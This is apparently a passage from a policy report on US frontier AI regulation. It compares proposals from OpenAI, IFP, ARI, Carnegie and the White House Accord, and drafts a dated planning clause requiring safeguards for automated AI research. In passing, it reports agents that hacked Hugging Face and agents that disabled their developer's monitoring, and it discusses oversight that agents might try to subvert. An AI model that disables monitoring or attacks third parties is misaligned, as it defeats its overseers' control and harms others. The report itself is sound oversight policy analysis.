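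Every framework would have to cover automated AI research. Each company would have to set thresholds at which it must respond, explain why its tests are sufficient, and state the conditions under which it would stop developing or deploying a model. Work would stop during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate.

These rules would make companies think about models they have not built, since a threshold for automated research may be higher than their current models can reach. But ARI writes that all standards should rest on actual capabilities and conduct, "not hypothetical or supposed capabilities". In 2026, OpenAI could argue that the automated researcher it expects in March 2028 is still hypothetical. A regulator could reject the safeguards for today's agents, but might have no standard for rejecting the lack of a plan for their successor. The blueprint's emergency power would not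 solve this problem. An order to halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which a missing plan for a system two years away would be unlikely to provide.

OpenAI's federal proposal gives officials much less power. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but its job would be "not to approve or block deployments". If it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan points out that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of an "automatic green light".

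Anthropic has asked for stricter rules. According to Khan, the framework it published eight days after OpenAI's would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Its chief executive proposed principles for legislation in November. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers holding it back at signs of trouble, whether they choose to or have to. The threat of a blocked deployment would give a company a reason to prepare, but the tests are run on a model that already exists, and a company could spend years building one before learning that its safeguards were inadequate.

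California might be able to improve frameworks without a new law. In a Carnegie report, Ziosi and coauthors list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One of them has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the advice may have some influence there. More detail would make vague promises easier to spot. However, SB 53 does not require that detail, so the state may have to persuade companies to write more. Companies could respond by describing at length how they monitor today's agents without addressing the next generation.

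The Carnegie paper also advises California to prepare to respond to recursive self-improvement, but it does not propose requiring companies to already have a plan.

### Preparing before the system exists

After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, Constantin reported in The Next Web. The change would settle whether the words "was trained" in the present definition cover such models. It would also set a small deadline, because developers would need some form of monitoring in place by the time training began.

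OpenAI wants to define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face hack fits this definition almost perfectly. The definition would not cover an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did in the events the company disclosed in October, because that involves no third party's controls. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls, which would address part of the problem. Neither change would affect a model that a company had announced but not started to train.

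IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines, with input from companies and independent evaluators, for a period in which AI capabilities grow extremely fast. The guidelines would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, specify how much human oversight automated research needs, and describe what a company should do when it reaches a threshold. For example, the company might move researchers and computing power from automated research to safety work, defences against misuse, or wider use of the AI it already has. IFP wants officials to write the guidelines in advance because they may not have time once that period begins.

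This kind of conditional planning is possible despite uncertainty about superintelligence, but nobody would have to follow the plans. IFP does not ask the government or companies to commit to a particular set of guidelines, and it sees the planning exercise itself as the main benefit. The American factories that had to plan but not to act did reduce their pollution, probably because many of the improvements were cheap, but taking computing power away from research during a race with competitors would be very expensive.

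The guidelines would also depend on CAISI, which is small compared with the companies it advises. IFP has previously suggested a staff of 184 for the agency and recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year. OpenAI took in that much every 19 hours or less, on average, in the third quarter of 2026.

Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing*, reports that state AI policy leaders from California, Illinois and New York have called for developers to agree with policymakers on the pace of development, with shared timelines and independent checks on compliance. A slower timetable would leave more time for safety research, but it would add planning only if the agreement also specified what had to be ready before the next stage could begin.

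### Whether officials know enough to set standards

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional in early 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, opposes government safety standards for now. Ball takes the danger seriously, and treats both a sharp acceleration in progress and the arrival of superintelligence within a couple of years of automated research as real possibilities. But Ball doubts that "bureaucrats sitting around a table" could write standards that improve on what the companies do, and thinks the attempt would probably make safety worse. Ball also expects more capable AI to change which standards are possible and desirable, so rules written today may soon look misguided.

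Ball instead proposes that private experts verify that companies follow their own frameworks, as auditors check financial statements. Early drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required audits. Ball thinks legislators were probably right to drop this requirement, because the drafts did not specify who the auditors would be or who would supervise them. Ball discloses advisory roles at two organisations in this field and a small stake in one of them, an AI insurance start-up.

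Verification would make broken promises easier to detect, but it could also strengthen companies' existing incentive to promise little.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, takes a similar position. It calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, is even more sceptical. Koonin thinks governments can regulate how people use AI within their own countries, but that the usual regulatory tools are weaker for frontier development because it is global.

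These arguments are strong against a law that tells every developer which alignment technique to use, but weaker against a planning duty, which can leave that choice to the company. Officials could ask a company how it intends to supervise an automated researcher, what evidence it has, and what it will do if the method fails, without knowing how to supervise one themselves. The company would not have to slow down to answer, which weakens the concern about foreign competitors.

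The sceptics' case is stronger again when it comes to judging the answers. ARI's examiners would need standards and expertise that hardly exist. Khan cites a precedent from cybersecurity, where Congress passed a law on reporting incidents in 2022 and officials had still not settled four years later which incidents companies must report. She also notes that there is no real pool of qualified AI auditors, and suggests that the government consider doing the auditing itself. There are only about five frontier developers, so a single public team might be quicker to set up than a new private industry, and easier to keep independent. Under ARI's proposal, the government would also carry out every examination at first.

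### Federal law and the threat to the state laws

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have prepared for one. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), each state lets developers satisfy certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. OpenAI wants a federal law that would override any state law regulating the same frontier safety risks.

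In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who are from opposite parties, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, one candidate for a federal law. Khan reports that it includes incident reporting and implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. These measures would help officials understand what companies are doing but would not require a company to plan for a future system.

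The usual argument for overriding state laws is that companies cannot operate under fifty sets of rules. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute commentary on Senator Cantwell's proposed frontier AI framework, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and says a federal law must replace it. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues instead that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts.

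CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, finds broad agreement on the outline of frontier regulation but continuing disputes over definitions and scope. The burden of having different state laws seems modest so far for frontier safety, because the three states' laws are so similar. That burden matters less than what would replace the state laws.

Khan's greatest concern is that Congress might cancel the state duties before the federal system works. For example, an act might take effect in January 2027, end those duties at once and give CAISI two years to develop its evaluations and certify assessors. OpenAI's automated researcher would then be due ten months before CAISI finished, and Illinois's audits, scheduled to start in 2028, would never begin. Khan acknowledges that Congress could avoid part of this gap by copying the duty to publish frameworks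 almost immediately, since the documents and templates already exist. It could not do the same for a measure of recursive self-improvement, because nobody has devised one.

ARI proposes a safer arrangement, in which complying with federal law would satisfy a state duty only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. States could still require more, so California could add a planning duty later. Under OpenAI's version, California would probably lose that option permanently, even if Congress never required a plan.

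The federal government already exercises some control without a statute of this kind. Companies cannot plan to meet its standards because, according to ARI, the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies had signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the Accord is not about AI that surpasses people.

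Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the commitments are voluntary and cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The Accord has calendar deadlines, which the state laws lack for future safeguards. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

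These deadlines require a company to have certain people, contracts and procedures, whatever it plans to build next. OpenAI could meet all of them and still have no method for supervising an automated researcher. The control standards could become more useful if they specified what a company must demonstrate before it lets AI agents run research on their own, but the reported deadlines don't require this. The auditors would at least start a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois, and a company could ask them for an outside opinion on its plans.

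Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding. That would give the deadlines legal force but would not change what is due.

### Which proposals add planning

The table puts the four questions about planning to each proposal.

| Proposal | Systems not yet built? | Named safeguards? | Date or event for safeguards? | Can anyone reject the plan? |
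|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, federal blueprint | Barely: companies track progress towards recursive self-improvement | No | No: an evaluation comes before public release, but safeguards need not pass it | No |
| OpenAI, request to amend SB 53 | No: only models in training or evaluation | Partly: monitoring and cybersecurity | Partly: monitoring from the start of training | No |
| IFP | Yes, in guidelines that officials write | Partly: preferred techniques and levels of oversight | Yes: thresholds that call for a response | No: the guidelines do not bind |
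| ARI | Partly: thresholds for automated research, but no standards for "hypothetical" capabilities | Partly: each company names its responses, above a federal minimum | Partly: each company sets conditions for stopping | Yes |
| Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors | Not yet: California should prepare to respond | Only if more detailed frameworks include them | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | Partly: internal controls for current work | No: its dates are for teams, auditors and standards | No |

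Only the IFP and ARI proposals would add substantial planning. OpenAI's amendment to SB 53 would add a little by requiring monitoring from the start of training. OpenAI's federal blueprint, the Carnegie advice and the Accord would mainly lead to more disclosure or to checks on what is disclosed.

IFP's proposal would prepare for AI systems that do not exist yet, but it would place no legal obligations on anyone. ARI would bind companies but hesitate to judge them on such systems. Congress could combine the two proposals by having officials describe in advance what a company must show before it automates most of its research, and by letting them reject a framework that does not address this. Even then, a company could put off work on the safeguards until it was close to automating that much of its research.

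## How a dated planning requirement could be written

A law that required developers to plan for superintelligence would have to specify which future systems a plan covers, what it contains, when it is due, who judges it and what happens if it fails. These choices depend on one another. For example, an early deadline achieves little unless someone can reject the plan, and even a strict reviewer can do little if the developer submits it a week before a training run.

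### Which systems a plan would cover

The California and New York frameworks apply to models that a developer has trained or is training, so a planning duty would need its own definition of a future system. Legislators could cover only the next model, as SB 1047 did. That definition is simple, but it gives officials at most one training run's notice. Legislators could instead cover any system that a company has announced as a goal, such as OpenAI's automated researcher. Anyone can check an announcement, but companies could escape the duty by announcing less, which would leave the public less informed than it is now.

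A better test is whether the developer intends to build, or expects to have, a system above a legally defined capability level within three years. Officials could check a developer's intentions against its budgets, board papers and orders for computing power. The law should cover expectations as well as intentions because a model can acquire abilities that nobody set out to give it.

Preparation might take roughly three years. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) write in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If reviewing and correcting a plan took another eight months, a developer would need at least 32 months. The two-year figure is rough, since the paper grew out of a two-day workshop of 20 experts and does not break the figure down by safeguard.

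### What the plan would contain

A plan would start with a forecast. The developer would describe what it expects the system to be able to do, and give the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having that system. The EU Code already requires companies to estimate when a model will pass the present risk tier, but lets them choose the form of the estimate. If every company used the same three probabilities, officials could compare the forecasts and check their accuracy later.

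The developer would then name each safeguard the system needs and say whether it is in use, works only in tests or is still a research problem. It would also say when it expects each safeguard to be ready and how many people are working on it. If a company expected its automated researcher in March 2028 and a reliable monitor in September 2028, it would have to explain what it would do in the six months between them.

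Evidence is harder to specify for a system that does not exist. A developer can still test a safeguard on current models and explain why the result should carry over to stronger ones. Clymer and colleagues recommend that oversight of AI agents inside a company should withstand the agents' attempts to subvert it, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. They also advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A planning rule could require every developer to answer questions based on both recommendations.

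The last part of the plan would cover what the developer would do if a safeguard is late or fails, such as delaying the system, giving it fewer permissions or limiting its computing power. The fallback has to rely on existing technology, or the plan replaces one unsolved problem with another. Delay always meets that condition, but shutting down a running system may not. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports that a bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would require developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system.

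Plans also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. The same approach would suit plans. For example, a developer that intended to supervise its automated researcher by reading its written reasoning would list readable reasoning as an assumption, and would have to file a new plan if that reasoning became unreliable.

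### When the plan would be due

| Deadline | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar date, such as 1 June 2027 | Anyone can tell whether a developer has met it, and the developer cannot move it | It may be too early for one company and too late for another whose research suddenly speeds up |
| A fixed period before the date the developer forecasts | It leaves time to build the safeguards | The developer can gain time by forecasting a later date |
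| Before an event, such as the start of a training run | Fast progress cannot overtake it | It leaves little time to build anything, and the developer may already have paid for the computers |

A deadline based on a forecast works much better with an early date from the developer's range than with the median. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance of having a system by July 2027 and a 50% chance by March 2028, and the rule requires a plan 12 months before the chosen date. If the rule used the 50% date, the plan would be due in March 2027, and the system would have an even chance of arriving less than a year later. Using the 10% date would move the deadline to July 2026 and reduce that chance to 10%, provided the developer's probabilities were accurate.

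Using the 10% date would also discourage vagueness, because a developer that widened its range would bring its own deadline forward. The developer could still move the whole range later. To make this harder, the law could require a senior officer to certify that the company uses the same forecast for its own budgets. ARI already wants each developer to name an officer responsible for its framework. Officials could also compare the forecast with what the company tells investors.

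If a plan is due before a particular event, the choice of event matters most. A model's public release is too late. Narayan points out that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that would normally block risky hacking. The start of training is early enough to prevent wasted spending, but developers train models in stages and could describe a new run as further work on an old model. A system's first use inside the company is easier to identify, but by then the company has paid for the system and wants to use it.

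Legislators could combine these deadlines. The first plans would be due on a calendar date, and later ones on dates set by the developer's forecast. Regardless of those dates, the developer would need an accepted plan before training and working safeguards before internal use.

### Who would judge the plan

A company's board could approve its plan, but it would face the same commercial pressure as the managers who wrote it. Private auditors would be more independent if the law stopped companies from choosing lenient ones. Even so, they could not verify everything. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

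The government should judge whether a plan is good enough, because that judgement shapes public policy. ARI would likewise keep the judgement of frameworks with the government. A public office could still hire outside experts to test particular safeguards.

The office would also need a standard for judging plans. If it checked only that the developer had filled in every part, a confidently worded plan with no substance would pass. Requiring proof that the safeguards will control the future system would reward overconfidence, as the approval of offshore oil-spill plans did, because nobody could honestly supply that proof.

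A more workable standard would have the office accept a plan if the evidence supports the developer's claims about each safeguard, the developer admits the gaps, and the fallback is feasible today. A company could then write that it does not know how to supervise an automated researcher, as long as it also committed not to use one until it knew how.

### What would follow a rejection

Fines as large as those in the present state laws would equal minutes of revenue for the largest developers. The bank regulators had more success with restrictions that ended once a bank had fixed its living will. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent might be a limit on the computing power its agents can use for research. A limit could take effect at once, but to enforce it officials would have to measure computing power inside the company. A ban on starting the training run is easier to check and fits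 the purpose of the plan more closely.

Before the office decides, the developer should have a chance to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. The developer should also have a right to appeal the decision to a court. The law must also set out what happens if the office misses its own deadline. Treating silence as acceptance would let plans escape review when officials were busiest, while treating it as rejection would let an understaffed office halt a company's work without giving a reason. Giving the office one short extension, then having a court order it to decide, would avoid both problems.

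### What the public would see

Full publication would allow the most scrutiny but could expose weaknesses in a company's controls. If only officials saw the plan, nobody else could tell whether they had reviewed it well. For audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. A planning law could require the public version to include at least the forecast dates, the name and expected date of each safeguard, and the office's decision with its reasons. If a company could show that its forecast dates were commercially sensitive, it might be allowed to publish them two years late, which would still let outsiders check their accuracy.

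### An illustrative clause

The wording below is the author's own illustration. It does not come from any law or bill, and it leaves the capability level blank.

> 1. A large frontier developer shall file a plan for each system above [capability level] that it intends to develop, or expects to have, within 36 months.
> 2. The plan shall state (a) the system's expected capabilities, and the dates by which the developer estimates a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having it; (b) each safeguard the system will need, the evidence that it will work and the date it will be ready; and (c) what the developer will do if a safeguard is late or fails.
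> 3. The first plans are due on 1 June 2027. Any later plan is due 32 months before the 10% date or 8 months before training starts, whichever is earlier. If a revised forecast makes a plan overdue, the developer shall file it within 60 days.
> 4. The office shall accept or reject a plan within three months and give reasons. The developer shall correct a rejected plan within three months, and the office shall decide on the correction within two months.
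> 5. The developer shall not start training the system until the office has accepted the plan. It shall not use the system, except to test it, until the office has confirmed that the safeguards work.
> 6. A developer does not breach this section merely because a forecast it made in good faith and on a reasonable basis proves wrong.
> 7. The developer shall publish the plan but may withhold details that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a safeguard. The office shall publish its decision.

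Paragraph 5 is the most important. Without it, a developer could file an honest plan showing that its safeguards would be six months late, and then go ahead anyway.

### Working backwards from March 2028

The timetable below works backwards from 1 March 2028, the assumed date on which OpenAI starts using its automated researcher. It assumes that the office rejects the first plan and accepts the corrected one, and that reviews take as long as the clause allows. Building the safeguards starts only after the plan is accepted, and officials then need a month to check the finished safeguards. The columns show the dates for different building times.

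| Step | 24 months to build | 12 months to build | 6 months to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan due | 1 June 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Office rejects it | 1 September 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 1 March 2027 |
| Corrected plan due | 1 December 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 |
| Office accepts it and building starts | 1 February 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Safeguards ready for checking | 1 February 2028 | 1 February 2028 | 1 February 2028 |
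| First use | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2028 |

By early December 2026, the first deadline had passed in every column. Under Clymer and colleagues' two-year estimate, OpenAI's plan would have been due before California passed SB 53.

A developer could save time by building its safeguards while officials review the plan. The first plan would then be due on 1 February 2026 if building took 24 months, or 1 February 2027 if it took 12. If building took six months, the eight-month review would take longer, so the plan would be due on 1 June 2027. The illustrative clause uses that date because it is the last one that leaves time for a full review before March 2028. However, a developer might spend three months on a safeguard that the office then rejects.

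The ban on training without an accepted plan would give the company a strong reason to write a good plan the first time. Suppose training takes six months. If the office accepted the plan at the first review, on 1 September 2027, OpenAI could start then and still meet its target. If the office accepted only the corrected version, on 1 February 2028, training would end in August, five months late.

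Some safeguards might not be ready by March 2028 however the work is scheduled. If work on one began in June 2027 and took two years, followed by the one-month check, the company could not use its automated researcher until July 2029. OpenAI has presumably started work on some of the safeguards it will need, so the real delay could be much shorter. Nobody outside the company can tell how long it would be, which is a good argument for requiring the plan.

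If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR has found, it would grow nearly fivefold in the eight months between the first filing and the final decision. The office would need to check during the review whether the plan's assumptions still held.

### What New York could do without a new statute

Section 1429 of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the office that administers the act some power to ask for plans. The office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". According to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), it may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples include information after a safety incident, the transmission of frameworks to the office, and "sharing plans and protocols". Davis Wright Tremaine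 notes that California's law gives its agency no comparably broad rulemaking power.

The phrase "sharing plans and protocols" could mean either that developers share their plans with the office or that they have plans for sharing information. The list is not exhaustive, so the office could ask for plans under either reading. Because "may consider" is weaker than "may adopt", a developer might argue that the office may only study such requirements. But the opening sentence already authorises rules, and there would be little point in letting the office consider requirements it could never impose.

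New York's courts would decide how far the office could go by asking whether it was filling in the legislature's policy or making its own. DiFiore (2018), in *Matter of LeadingAge N.Y., Inc. v Shah*, sets out four considerations:

- whether the agency made value judgements between broad policy goals;
- whether it filled in details or wrote on a clean slate;
- whether the legislature had tried and failed to agree on the matter;
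- whether the agency used special expertise.

The case concerned limits on spending by health care providers that received state money. The court upheld a cap on the share of state funds going to administration and a limit of $199,000 in state funds for each executive's pay. The legislature had told the health department to spend public money efficiently, and both rules served that goal. The court struck down another rule, which could penalise a provider for paying an executive more than $199,000 even out of private money.

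Applied to the RAISE Act, the four considerations favour rules about information and count against rules that stop a company from doing something.

| Possible rule | Could the office adopt it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers send their frameworks to the office | Yes | Section 1429 mentions it |
| Frameworks describe the next capability threshold and its safeguards | Probably | The act already requires detail on thresholds and mitigations |
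| Developers file forecasts and a schedule for their safeguards | Arguably | It is a reporting duty, but it concerns models nobody has trained |
| Plans meet a minimum standard of safety | Probably not | The act gives the office no standard to apply |
| Developers cannot train or use a system without an accepted plan | Almost certainly not | The legislature repealed a similar prohibition |

The act's history is the biggest obstacle to the last rule. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals struck down a state council's ban on smoking in many indoor places, a measure lawmakers had considered but not adopted. New York's legislature went further with the RAISE Act, passing a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk and then removing it. An office that brought back something similar by regulation would be reversing that decision.

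A forecasting rule has a better chance, because the original act contained no forecasting duty that lawmakers could have removed. The office should write it as a question about the developer's procedures and expectations, because a system that nobody has started to train is not yet a "frontier model" under the act.

Breaking such a rule might also carry a penalty. The act penalizes a large developer that fails to send a "compliant document" required "under this article", and a court could read those words to include documents that the office's rules require. The office could then refer to the Attorney General any company that filed nothing or left out a required part.

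A planning requirement would need to address secrecy. The New York State Senate's S. 8828 exempts incident reports and internal-use risk assessments from the state's public records law, but does not mention plans. The act lets developers redact only documents they publish under its transparency section. The office could avoid part of the problem by putting the new questions in the framework or the quarterly summaries, which existing protections cover. Otherwise, a developer would have to rely on the public records law's general exceptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

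The timing is tight but possible. Under the New York State Senate's *Rule making procedure*, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule at least 60 days before adopting it. If the office published a proposal in the first week of January 2027, it could adopt the rule in early March, leaving developers almost three months to write a plan by 1 June.

The office may not have enough people to move that fast. It announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, in September 2026. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), staff from the Department of Financial Services with expertise in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the act, and more full-time staff were due to join. The state might also draw on its universities. SUNY, the state university system, describes a planned hub at Binghamton University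 for technical research on AI safety, security and transparency.

A power to reject plans would need a new law. Governor Hochul has said she will explore ways to build on the RAISE Act, and Spangler reports that the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". A requirement to plan for future systems would fit that effort.

### Whether planning now is premature

Developers can plan for future systems despite uncertainty, though they may object that they don't know enough to do so. A company can give probabilities if it can't name a date, and it can describe the test it would use to choose between two monitoring methods if it doesn't yet know which will work.

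Developers may also have some warning, despite the uncertainty. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether AI systems will rapidly improve themselves, but they think the growing automation of AI development is unlikely to surprise developers. Companies can track how much code their agents write, how long a task the agents can complete and how useful technical staff find them. A plan could attach a response to each measure.

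The reply holds for systems that a company expects within about three years. It is much weaker for a superintelligence far more capable than those systems, because a developer might be unable to say which capabilities matter or how to test a safeguard against them. An honest plan for such a system may contain little more than a promise not to build it until certain questions are answered. That promise would still be valuable if a regulator could enforce it, but it would only set a condition for going ahead and would not include a way to control the system.

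### Lawsuits over wrong forecasts

A company that must publish a date may fear being sued if the date proves wrong. In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 addressed a similar problem by creating a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements such as profit forecasts. A company can defeat an investor's lawsuit if it labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the investor fails to prove that whoever made the statement knew it was false.

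This protection would not automatically cover an AI developer's plan. It applies only to private lawsuits, so regulators can still act. It also covers only companies that already file reports with the federal securities regulator, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A privately owned developer preparing to sell shares to the public would therefore not be covered. A state planning law would need its own protection, which still could not block a federal securities claim.

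The RAISE Act already contains most of the necessary legal protection, because it gives private individuals no right to sue and excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. This standard suits planning better than a copy of the federal protection for forecasts would. A regulator preparing for a dangerous system needs to know what the company really expects, and some courts have read the federal law to protect even a forecast the company knew was false, as long as it came with adequate warnings.

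The protection should cover only predictions, such as "We expect the system in March 2028." It should not cover statements of present fact, such as "Forty people are working on the monitor," or commitments, such as "We will not use the system without the monitor." If the law excused those too, a company could mislead officials or break its word without consequence. With that limit, the reply to the objection holds for state penalties, and filing the most sensitive dates confidentially would reduce the remaining risk from investors.

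### Whether the First Amendment allows it

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. An article on Mondaq lists compelled speech among the arguments the federal government could use against the RAISE Act's existing disclosure and framework duties. A duty to forecast would be more vulnerable to that argument, because a forecast is partly an opinion.

The most helpful precedent for a planning law is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to disclose that clients who lost might still owe costs. Under *Zauderer*, a government can usually require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient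 test to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded services, including abortion, because the notices did not concern the clinics' own services and abortion was controversial.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that part of a law probably violated the First Amendment. That part required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation, which the court said compelled them to reveal their opinions on contested questions. An AI developer could argue that a state was likewise forcing it to take a position on whether superintelligence is near and how dangerous it would be.

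The same court had decided an even closer case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a few weeks earlier. It concerned a California law that made online businesses assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and write a "timed plan" to reduce the risk. The court found this duty probably unconstitutional too, because it made companies judge which speech was harmful to children. The court accepted that a duty to assess other kinds of risk might raise no problem. A plan to stop an AI agent from disabling its monitoring has little to do with anyone's speech, so a law requiring such plans would be easier to defend than the one in *NetChoice*.

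A state could strengthen the requirement further by asking for the forecast a company already uses internally, without requiring the company to agree that superintelligence is dangerous or even possible. The state could also make the plan a condition of carrying out a hazardous activity, as the federal government does with offshore drilling, and keep the published part mostly factual.

A court could still strike down a duty to publish the plan. Facts about staff, tests and existing safeguards fit *Zauderer* reasonably well, but a published estimate of when a company will build a dangerous system fits less well. New York's federal courts do not have to follow the two California decisions, though they may find them persuasive. To limit the risk, a legislature could put the duties to file and to publish in separate sections, so that the regulator would still receive the plan if a court struck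 down publication. The RAISE Act already has a clause that preserves the rest of the law if a court invalidates one part.

### Secrets and attackers

The objection that publication helps competitors and attackers is sound for technical details, so the illustrative clause lets developers withhold them. The objection is weaker for the broad contents of a plan. OpenAI itself announced its March 2028 target, and an attacker learns little from reading that a company expects to finish improving its monitoring in September.

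Confidential filing creates its own risk, because a state office that held detailed descriptions of the weaknesses at every leading AI company would attract hackers and foreign governments. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive parts at the company's premises and keeping no copies. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for auditors, in which a few team members see certain information on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The office would then hold the dates, the list of safeguards and its own findings, which are enough to tell whether a company is falling behind its plan.
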